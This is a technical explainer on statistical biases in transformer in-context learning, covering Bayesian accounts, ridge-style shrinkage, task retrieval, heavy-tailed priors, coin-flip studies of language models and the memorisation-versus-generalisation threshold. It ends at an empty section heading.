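# Systematic Biases in In-Context Learning in Transformers

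## In-context learning and what counts as a bias in it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The networks in question are almost always transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. Give such a model the line

*maison → house, chat → cat, chien →*

and it will very likely continue with "dog", although nobody told it to translate. The whole line is the prompt. Each French word with its English partner is an example (an input with its label), "chien" is the query, and the rule that links inputs to labels, here translation from French to English, is the task.

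Models make systematic mistakes when they learn in context. Their predictions lean towards tasks that were common in training, simple rules, averages of the labels in the prompt, and examples in certain positions. Researchers call each of these tendencies a bias, meaning a regular error or preference in prediction, not social prejudice. They use the word in at least three senses, and a model can be biased in one sense without being biased in another.

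### How a transformer processes a prompt

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the token that really comes next in the training text gets as much probability as possible. For a sequence $z_1,\dots,z_T$ the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_t).$$

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that in-context learning needs no other training rule. It uses the conditional probabilities that this rule produces. "Chien →" is text to continue, and the two pairs before it change which continuation is probable.

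They do so through attention, the operation on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer. Each token enters a layer as a vector, and three learned matrices turn that vector into a query, a key and a value. (Every token has a query vector of this kind; the clash with the query at the end of the prompt is an accident of terminology.) The layer compares the query of token $t$ with the key of each token $j$ by a dot product, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the values with those weights:

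$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors of the tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights in a row are positive and sum to one. The causal mask $M$ adds 0 to the score when $j\le t$ and $-\infty$ when $j>t$, which gives every later token a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the token it has to predict during training. In the French prompt, the layer processes "maison" with no access to "chat", whereas the last arrow can attend to the whole line. This asymmetry is one source of the order effects in in-context learning.

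Suppose the last arrow's scaled scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "house" and far below zero for everything else. The weights are $e^2/(e^2+e)\approx 0.73$ and $0.27$, and the output is the average of the two value vectors with those weights. One such average is unlikely to produce "dog". Transformers therefore run several attention heads in parallel, pass the result through a small feed-forward network at each position, and repeat this over many layers, so that later layers can attend to what earlier ones have computed.

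One such circuit, the induction head, matters for much of the research. It is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and attends to the tokens that followed them. This takes two layers. In the first, each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token, so in the sequence A B … A, the position holding B also carries the information "preceded by A". In the second layer, the query vector at the final A matches this information, so the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. On the French prompt, a head that matches single tokens would favour wrong answers. The current token is an arrow, and earlier arrows preceded "house" and "cat", so the head would raise the probability of repeating one of those words.

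### Two testbeds

It's hard to tell how much of the answer "dog" came from the examples in the prompt. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selecting a rule the model acquired in training from learning a new one from the prompt, and the model could be answering French vocabulary questions almost entirely by selection. The exact mix of tasks in web text is also unknown, so nobody can compute what an ideal predictor would have answered. Researchers avoid both problems by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks whose distribution they choose.

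Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the first standard testbed, linear regression. For each prompt the experimenter draws a fresh weight vector $w$ from a standard normal distribution, draws inputs $x_i$ in the same way, and sets $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The prompt is the list $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ followed by a query input, and training minimises the squared error of the predicted labels. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, the network's own weights can't store the answer. They can only store a procedure for working it out. In one dimension, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the least-squares procedure gives

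$$\hat w=\frac{x_1y_1+x_2y_2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}=\frac{2+8}{5}=2,$$

and so predicts 6 for the query 3. Trained transformers come very close to least squares on weight vectors they have never met, according to the summary by Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, who also note that least squares is the best possible predictor in this set-up. (Once the labels contain noise, the best prediction lies closer to zero than least squares does, an effect called shrinkage.)

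The other testbed comes from Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities. The experimenter draws a new table for every sequence, with each row uniform over all possible rows, and the model has to infer the table from the sequence so far. If the chain has $k$ symbols, and symbol $i$ has occurred with a successor $N_i$ times, $c_{ij}$ of them with successor $j$, then the best estimate of the probability of going from $i$ to $j$ is

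$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

In the sequence *a b a b a a b a*, the symbol *a* has four successors, three of them *b*, so the formula gives *b* a probability of $4/6\approx0.67$, compared with its raw frequency of 0.75. The extra 1 and $k$ come from the uniform distribution over tables, and their effect shrinks as the counts grow.

Edelman and colleagues mostly used chains with two or three symbols and transformers with two attention layers. The trained models came close to the best possible loss by using a statistical version of the induction head. The second layer spreads its weight over all positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, and averaging over those positions yields the transition frequencies. This is one of the cleanest results in this literature, but it holds under favorable conditions. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that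 the study assumed unlimited training data and did not test what happens when the prior changes.

### Three meanings of bias

The oldest meaning of bias is the statistical one. For a fixed task $f$ and query $x$, the bias is the model's average prediction over repeated draws of the examples, minus the true value. If $M(P)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $P$, this is $\mathbb{E}[M(P)]-f(x)$. It is defined separately for each task, so the same predictor can have a positive bias on one task and a negative one on another.

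Inductive bias is a preference among rules that fit the examples equally well. The examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ fit both $y=2x$ and $y=2^x$, but for the query 3 the two rules give 6 and 8, and nothing in the prompt determines which is right. Every predictor faces this problem. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm can beat all others across all possible tasks unless it makes assumptions about where the data come from. An inductive bias is therefore not an error in itself, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the tasks.

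In the third meaning, bias is the difference $M(P)-B(P)$, where $B(P)$ is the prediction of the Bayes predictor whose prior is the training distribution. A Bayes predictor starts from a prior, which is the weight given to each possible task before any examples. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the examples under that task, rescales the weights to sum to one, and uses them to average the tasks' predictions. When tasks are drawn from the prior, no predictor has a lower expected error.

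There is good reason to expect that departure to be small. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument for next-token training. A network's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the Bayes predictor's distribution over sequences and the network's. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. So a sufficiently expressive network trained to full convergence becomes the Bayes predictor for its training distribution, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Both conditions are idealisations, as the paper stresses for large language models.

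The Bayes predictor by definition has no bias in this third sense. It does have an inductive bias, because its prior ranks rules that fit the data equally well, and it has a statistical bias on most individual tasks. The claim that transformers are biased is therefore incomplete without a standard of comparison.

### Splitting the error in two

For any single prompt, the model's error splits at the Bayes prediction:

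$$M(P)-f(x)=\big[M(P)-B(P)\big]+\big[B(P)-f(x)\big].$$

So far this is trivial, since it only subtracts a quantity and adds it back. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build on what happens after squaring both sides and averaging over prompts from the training distribution. The cross term drops out. Under squared error, $B(P)$ is exactly the average of $f(x)$ over the tasks that the prompt leaves open, so for a given prompt the second bracket averages to zero while the first is a fixed number. What remains is

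$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(M-B)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(B-f)^2\big].$$

They call the first term on the right the Bayes gap and the second the posterior variance. The Bayes gap depends on the model, and better training can shrink it. The posterior variance is the same for every model and falls only as the prompt includes more examples.

Wakayama and Suzuki measured the gap by training a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which they could compute the Bayes predictor exactly. The gap shrank as they used more training prompts or longer ones. A formula using both the number of prompts and their length explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only one of them explained 3% or less. With enough training, the transformer's error closely tracked the Bayes predictor's. Their bound on the gap covers only a simplified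 transformer that weights all examples equally, but the split holds for any predictor.

The cross term, however, vanishes only when averaged over the whole training distribution. On a single task, the second bracket usually has a definite sign and can add to the first bracket or offset it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) judges any in-context learning algorithm by its Bayes gap. This is a sensible way to grade the training, but a model with a Bayes gap of zero can still be badly wrong on the next task.

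A coin makes this concrete. Suppose a model has trained only on sequences of flips from fair coins, and its training was perfect. Now it meets a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The prior gives fair coins all the weight, so no evidence can shift it, and the model goes on predicting heads with probability 0.5 for as long as the flips continue. Its Bayes gap on these sequences is zero and its statistical bias is −0.4. Other training mixes give other Bayes predictors:

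| Coins in training | Predicted chance of heads after 9 heads in 10 flips | After 18 heads in 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% fair, 1% landing heads 90% of the time | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Every degree of unfairness equally common | 0.83 | 0.86 |

All three rows show ideal predictors, and all three fall short of 0.9. The differences between them come entirely from the prior.

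This affects prompt design. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) finds that a prompt with 70% heads is not always the most effective way to make a coin-flip predictor produce 70% heads, because the best prompt depends on the training distribution. Under the mix in the last row of the table, the predicted probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so a prompt of eight flips with six heads (75%) gives exactly 0.7.

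Large language models show something similar. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave them sequences of biased coin flips and found that they often start from a skewed prior but then update broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Most of the deviation came from the prior. This can't show that the models' Bayes gap is small, because nobody has their true training mix to compare against, but it does suggest examining the prior first.

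### Input shift and task shift

Unlike the perfect fair-coin model, a real network is constrained by training only on prompts that occur in training. Nine heads in ten flips happen about 1% of the time with a fair coin, so the network is often trained to answer 0.5 there, but ninety heads in a hundred flips happen less than once in ten quadrillion sequences. A real network's answer to such a prompt depends on how it extrapolates, which the Bayes argument doesn't cover.

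A prompt can fall outside the training distribution in two ways. Under input shift, the inputs follow a new distribution but the tasks stay the same. For example, training inputs might lie near 0 and the prompt's inputs near 10, with $y=w\cdot x$ in both cases. Under task shift, the input distribution stays the same but the tasks are new, as when the labels follow $y=x^2$, or in the earlier example of the 90% coin.

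Input shift and task shift affect different parts of the error. Under input shift, the Bayes predictor remains the right target because its beliefs about the rule depend on how labels relate to inputs, not on how the inputs were chosen. The shift can only make the network approximate that predictor less well. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the Bayes gap then changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two prompt distributions. Task shift can make the target itself wrong, so that even a network that matches it perfectly is left with an error. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if a task had zero probability under the training prior and calls for behaviour unlike anything in the training mix, there may be no prompt that gets the model to perform it well, and the model's weights have to be changed.

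A task shift need not be harmful, however. When Garg and colleagues rescaled their test prompts in the regression testbed, scaling up the inputs hurt the transformer's predictions far more than scaling up the weight vector $w$. Without noise, and with as many examples as dimensions, least squares recovers $w$ whatever its size, so a longer $w$ doesn't increase the ideal predictor's error. This helps explain why scaling $w$ did less damage, but larger inputs don't increase the ideal predictor's error either. The damage from larger inputs was therefore part of the Bayes gap. The transformer had learned a procedure that matched least squares on inputs of the usual size but not on larger ones.

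## The pull towards tasks that were common in training

A transformer that matched the Bayes predictor perfectly would still make the same errors, which are biased towards tasks that were common in training.

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to describe in-context learning in these terms, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their model of training text, every document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs how one word leads to the next. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it has to do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the continuation of "Marie Curie was" depends on the kind of text. Biographies usually go from name to nationality,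 and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave "Polish" the highest probability.

Writing $\theta$ for the task, the Bayes predictor's average over tasks is

$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(y\mid\text{prompt},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt}),\qquad p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\propto p(\theta)\,p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta).$$

A task's weight is thus its prior times its fit to the prompt. To see how strong the prior is, take a common task A and a rare task B. If the examples are independent given the task,

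$$\log\frac{p(A\mid\text{prompt})}{p(B\mid\text{prompt})}=\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(\text{example }i\mid A)}{p(\text{example }i\mid B)}.$$

The first term stays fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples. Suppose A was a thousand times as common as B in training, and each example is twice as probable under B as under A. Ten examples make the two tasks about equally probable, since $2^{10}=1024$. If A was a million times as common, it takes twenty. So it takes surprisingly few examples to overcome rarity, unless B never occurred in training, as with the 90% coin for a model trained only on fair coins.

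Prompts complicate this, because real documents don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every join between examples is improbable text and adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor still settles on the right concept if each example contains more evidence about the concept than the joins can distort. They also trained small transformers on about ten million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. It did not rise when the training text had only one concept, and in-context learning failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if those concepts had a prior of zero. The theory does not explain why networks with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on the smallest vocabulary but had in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. The loss is averaged over ordinary documents, so it may be a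 poor measure of performance on text as unusual as prompts.

### Shrinkage in linear regression

The regression testbed shows the size of the pull exactly. Let the labels be $y_i=w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the training distribution draw $w$ from a normal distribution with mean $w_0$ and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. Multiplying prior by fit and taking the negative logarithm gives, up to a constant,

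$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior (the distribution over tasks after the examples) is again normal, and its mean sits at the minimum. Setting the gradient to zero yields

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top y+\lambda w_0),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The Bayes prediction for a query $x$ is $\hat w\cdot x$. Statisticians know this estimator, usually with $w_0=0$, as ridge regression. Over repeated draws of the noise the labels average to $Xw$, and substituting that gives the bias:

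$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w]-w=-\lambda\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}(w-w_0).$$

With one-dimensional inputs that all equal 1, this reduces to $-\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}(w-w_0)$. The prior then acts like $\lambda$ extra examples whose labels all equal the prior mean.

Take a true slope of 3, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise with variance 1. The expected estimate is $3n/(n+1)$, which is 2.4 after 4 examples and 2.97 after 99. Noisier labels strengthen the pull, and a wider prior weakens it:

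| Noise variance | Prior variance | Expected slope after 1 example | After 4 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.40 | 2.82 | 2.99 |

An ideal predictor still shrinks its estimates because shrinkage also reduces the effect of noise. In the first row, with 4 examples, the squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is 0.16, so the expected squared error in the slope is 0.52. Least squares has no bias and an error of only 0.25. But a slope of 3 is rare under the prior, and averaged over all slopes in the training distribution, ridge has an error of 0.20, while least squares stays at 0.25. Ridge does a little better on the 87% of training tasks with slopes between -1.5 and 1.5, and worse on the rest.

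In the matrix version of the formula, the pull can persist for queries that differ from the examples, because it fades only in directions where the inputs are large enough to reveal the slope. If the second coordinate of every input in the prompt is zero, the estimate of the second slope stays at the prior mean however long the prompt gets, so the answer to a query with a large second coordinate comes largely from training.

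### Retrieving a task or learning one

A single bell-shaped prior pulls only towards its mean. Training text has several clusters of common tasks, such as translation and arithmetic, with not much in between. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) models these clusters as groups of regression tasks. Group $m$ has a share $\pi_m$ of the training tasks, a typical slope vector $w_m$ and a typical location for its inputs. Because the groups differ in their inputs, the inputs are evidence about the task even before any label appears.

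The Bayes predictor now uses the slope

$$\tilde w=\sum_m \tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m.$$

Here $\tilde w_m$ is the ridge estimate that takes group $m$'s typical slope as its prior mean, and $\tilde\pi_m$ is the group's share multiplied by its fit to the prompt. As examples are added, the weights $\tilde\pi_m$ can shift exponentially fast, as in the thousand-to-one example, while the slopes $\tilde w_m$ move at the pace of $n/(n+\lambda)$, which is slow when the tasks within a group are very similar. A short prompt therefore mostly selects a group, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. With a long prompt, the slopes move to fit the examples, whichever group they started from, and this is task learning.

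Retrieval can pick the wrong group. In one of their simulations, the first group has inputs around +1 and slopes near −1, and the second has inputs around −1 and slopes near +1. The prompt has inputs around +1, like the first group, and a slope of +1, like the second. The labels in training were noisy (variance 4), so the predictor gives them less weight, and each example on average multiplies the odds of the first group, the wrong one, by roughly $e$. The slopes within a group have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so $\lambda=4/0.0025=1600$, and it takes hundreds of examples to move a group's slope far. The error rises as the predictor assigns more probability to the wrong group, and it falls again only once task learning dominates.

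They call this early ascent and prove that it must happen if the groups are narrow enough and the most misleading group's predictions are worse than those the predictor makes with no examples. It can't happen on average over the training distribution, where extra examples never raise a Bayes predictor's expected squared error. It occurs on particular tasks, in this case one that combines the inputs of one group with the rule of another.

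Language models show the same curve. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues, who saw a similar dip in their artificial data, suspected that the unfamiliar format of prompts was the cause. Lin and Lee suspect that the model retrieves the wrong skill. In a small demonstration, they gave GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, followed by a second English question. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. The LAMBADA scores are consistent with either explanation, and both could be true.

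The same mechanism explains how wrong labels can help. If an example's input and format are enough to identify a familiar task, the label hardly matters. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with problems of the form "73(?)80=154", in which every answer was the sum plus one. They scored the replies once against ordinary addition and once against the altered rule:

| Examples in the prompt | Error rate, ordinary addition | Error rate, sum plus one |
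|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

With no examples, the model often replied that it couldn't tell what "(?)" meant. Two wrong sums were enough to suggest addition, and the model then mostly added correctly. By eight examples, it had largely switched to the altered rule. For ordinary addition, up to about two wrong examples helped, and more than that led to fewer correct answers.

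GPT-4's behaviour fits the Bayesian account only if its prior allows for mistakes in the examples. Otherwise, a single example such as 73 + 80 = 154 would have ruled out ordinary addition. Such a prior is plausible for a model trained on web text, but the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-4 has one.

Random labels should fail in the same way, since they also eventually outweigh the prior. Earlier work found that, with up to 32 examples, classification was nearly as accurate with random labels as with true ones. Lin and Lee tested longer prompts on GPT-4 and several open models and found that the error began to rise much sooner with random labels than with true ones.

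### Rare tasks and heavy-tailed priors

In the ridge formula, the bias grows in proportion to the distance between the task and the prior mean. This is because the prior is a normal distribution, whose density drops so steeply that distant tasks have almost no probability. A heavy-tailed distribution assigns more probability to extreme values. The standard example is Student's t-distribution, whose density falls off like $|w|^{-(\nu+1)}$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. A smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails, and $\nu=\infty$ gives the normal distribution.

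For long prompts with all inputs equal to 1, the pull is approximately $\sigma^2/n$ times the steepness of the log prior at the true slope. With noise variance 1 and priors of variance 1, this gives

$$\text{normal: }\frac{w}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{Student-t, }\nu=3:\ \frac{4w}{(1+w^2)\,n}.$$

Under the heavy-tailed prior, a sufficiently extreme task is pulled less than a moderately unusual one. The pull falls from $1.2/n$ at a slope of 3 to $0.4/n$ at a slope of 10, whereas under the other prior it rises from $3/n$ to $10/n$.

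Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a much more general version. After $T$ observations from a task $\theta^*$, the expected distance between the true task and the tasks that the posterior still favours is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

plus a term of order $(\log T)/T$ that hardly depends on the prior. Here $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the prior density at the true task, and the distance is a Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The observations may depend on one another, as words in a text do. For a slope of 10, the logarithm is about 51 under the normal prior and about 10 under the Student-t prior with $\nu=3$, so the guarantee needs about a fifth as many examples to bring this term down to the same level.

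However, heavy tails make the prior harder to learn from a finite number of training tasks. A few extreme tasks can dominate a heavy-tailed sample, so two samples of the same size may look quite different. A second theorem in the same paper bounds the difference between the network's loss on its training tasks and its expected loss on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, but it is larger when the prior has heavier tails or when the observations within a sequence depend more strongly on one another.

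Azizian and Hasan tested both predictions by training transformers on regression with eight-dimensional inputs and prompts of up to 64 examples. They drew the training slopes from Student-t distributions with $\nu$ of 3, 5, 10 and infinity, all scaled to the same variance, and drew the test slopes from normal distributions centred increasingly far from zero. With unlimited training tasks, the normal prior did best near zero and the heavy-tailed priors did best far away. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage on the distant slopes. On a randomly drifting process that keeps returning towards a mean, heavy tails again helped under large shifts and did little harm when there was no shift.

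These results support the practical advice better than the theory behind it. The noise variance in the regression experiment was 0.25, so $\lambda=0.25$ for the normal prior, and after 64 examples an ideal predictor would shrink the slopes by only about 0.4%. The shift would therefore barely affect its error. Indeed, the ridge regression that the paper plots for comparison has the same error at every shift. So the error that grew with the shift must have been mostly Bayes gap, because the network had rarely trained on large slopes and approximated the ideal predictor poorly there. On this reading, heavy tails helped by adding more large slopes to the training data. But wider normal distributions also add more large slopes, and training on them changed only the performance near zero, which this doesn't explain. Azizian and Hasan describe their evidence for the posterior mechanism as indirect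 because they measured prediction errors, not the posterior.

### What a large enough transformer can achieve

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, separate these two ways in which a task shift does harm. With $M$, $B$ and $f$ as before (network, Bayes predictor and truth), and true values of size at most $R$, they prove that on the shifted tasks

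$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(M-f)^2\big]\le 4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,\mathcal{E}}+2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(B-f)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the Bayes gap on the training distribution and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is large when the test contains many tasks that were rare in training. The shift multiplies the Bayes gap. If that gap is small enough, even a severe shift leaves only the second term, the error of the ideal predictor on the new tasks.

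The divergence can be very large, and it depends strongly on the tails of the training distribution. If the training slopes follow a standard normal distribution and the test slopes follow the same distribution shifted by 3, then $\chi^2$ is about 8,100. If the training slopes instead follow a Student-t distribution with $\nu=3$ and the same variance, $\chi^2$ drops to about 56. The theorem assumes bounded functions, so this example only illustrates the scale. The drop is another reason to think that heavy tails helped the regression networks by improving coverage.

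For the second term, Ma and colleagues consider training mixes of easy and hard tasks. The tasks are curves or surfaces, and a smoother function is easier to learn because nearby examples reveal more about it. With smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives) and $d$-dimensional inputs, they prove that a wide enough transformer with enough training data has an expected squared error of at most

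$$C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

after $n$ examples. Nobody has to tell the network how smooth the function is. In one dimension, ten times as many examples reduce this bound by a factor of 6.3 when $\beta=2$ and 7.7 when $\beta=4$. The paper also proves a matching lower bound: even a method that knew the distribution of test tasks in advance could not achieve a faster rate.

This is compatible with the pull towards common tasks, because the theorem concerns how fast the error falls as prompts get longer. How common each level of difficulty was in training affects only the constant $C$, so the error on a hard task that was rare in training can still be large at ten examples. The network and its training set must both grow with the size of the shift, but the theorem gives no figure for how large either must be. It also does not cover test tasks of a kind that training excluded.

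In the accompanying simulations, a 24-layer transformer received 30 examples with five-dimensional inputs and labels that depended on a single input direction. Its error fell as smoothness increased, in about the proportion the theorem predicts, and a moderate task shift made little difference.

### Coin flips in language models

Gupta and colleagues measured language models' skewed priors by asking open models to complete 50 variants of a sentence about a coin flip. Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often an unfair coin lands heads, models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always land on the same side.

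Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips were enough to improve the predictions markedly, but even a hundred did not make them fully match the coin's probabilities. In a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest tended to use the flips less well than the smaller ones.

The ridge formula has a close counterpart here. Suppose the prior is a Beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown probability, with mean $m$ and a strength equivalent to $s$ earlier flips. After $n$ flips of a coin with heads probability $p$, the expected prediction is off by

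$$\frac{s}{s+n}\,(m-p).$$

For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prior with mean 0.7 and strength 10 gives an expected error of 0.38 after three flips and 0.05 after a hundred.

The models did not quite follow this curve, because they gave less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 flips, and fitted a modified Bayes rule that multiplies all earlier counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. With $\gamma=1$, this is the ordinary rule. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total count never exceeds about $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips, so the latest flip makes up at least about $1-\gamma$ of it. The fitted value was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, equivalent to a memory of about eight flips, and 0.33 for OLMoE, where the latest flip accounts for two thirds of the prediction.

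Forgetting removes the initial preference for heads faster than Bayes' rule would, but at the price of predictions that never settle. It also weakens the paper's conclusion that the prior is mainly to blame. A memory of one or two flips is a strange way to estimate a fixed coin. In fairness, the coin in this test was not fixed, and an ideal predictor that expected coins to change would discount old flips too. (Whether any prior at all could produce the models' predictions is a harder question, which needs tests of exchangeability.)

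In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with fixed coins, showing seven open models 100 flips one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, consistent with shrinkage. The larger models frequently overshot, predicting near 0% or 100% for coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time.

A smooth prior such as the Beta distribution can't produce an overshoot, since its predictions always lie between the prior mean and the observed frequency, but a prior concentrated on a few values can. For example, a predictor that considered only fair coins and coins with 90% heads, both equally likely at the start, would predict heads with probability 0.89 after 75 heads in 100 flips. The overshoot may also come from the prompt, which asked the models to predict the next flip. A model that simply names the likelier side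 will put most of its probability on one answer, whatever it has inferred about the coin. Samanta and colleagues also found that the smaller models could respond quite differently when the same flips arrived in a single message, which no prior over coins can explain.

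## Recalling old tasks when training had too few

When training covers only a few tasks, the ideal prior is concentrated on those tasks. Suppose that in the regression testbed the experimenter draws $K$ weight vectors once, $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(K)}$, from a standard normal distribution, and reuses them for the whole of training instead of drawing a new one for every prompt. The Bayes predictor for this training distribution gives each listed vector the same prior weight and every other vector none. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its estimate after $n$ examples is

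$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,w^{(k)},\qquad p_k\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-w^{(k)}\cdot x_i\big)^2\Big),$$

where the $p_k$ sum to one. This is the memorising predictor. It scores each listed task by its squared error on the examples and averages the tasks with those weights, so a network that computes it has to store the list.

The generalising predictor uses the whole normal distribution as its prior, so it does not need a list of the training tasks. It is the ridge estimator given earlier with $w_0=0$ and $\lambda=\sigma^2$, which gives $\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$.

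Suppose the list contains just two slopes, −1 and 2, the noise variance is 0.25, and every input equals 1. Given one example with label 2, the memorising predictor estimates the slope as 2.00, while ridge regression estimates 1.60 because it still shrinks towards zero. Memorising therefore needs fewer examples when the task is on the list. If the prompt instead contains four examples from a new task with slope 1, all with label 1, ridge regression estimates 0.94, but the memorising predictor still estimates 2.00, the nearest slope on its list. More such examples increase the weight it gives to this wrong slope.

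The convergence argument of Genewein and colleagues implies that a network trained for long enough on the list should become the memorising predictor. A network that generalises instead has a Bayes gap, and this departure from the Bayes predictor allows it to solve new tasks.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers do either, depending on $K$. They used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They trained each network on 128 million prompts, regardless of the list's length, and then tested it on the listed tasks, with fresh inputs and noise, and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

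Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor, with the lowest possible error on those tasks and a large error on new ones. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor does too, because a long enough list of tasks contains something close to any new task, but the networks came close to ridge regression with far fewer tasks.

Next, they increased the number of training prompts without adding tasks. Up to a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra repetition favoured memorising, as expected. Above that threshold, extra training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the standard training run included each task about 3,900 times, and the network still did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway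 between two training tasks.

Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't fully explain the networks' performance on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed task in the memorising predictor with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks, and the networks still did better than this blurred version. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, networks above the threshold approached the ideal predictor for that distribution, so the normal prior isn't built into the architecture.

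The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about $2^{14}$ at 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ at 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which is exponential in the dimension. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. These results suggest that storage capacity matters, but they don't show how a network stores a task.

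### The circuits behind the two predictors

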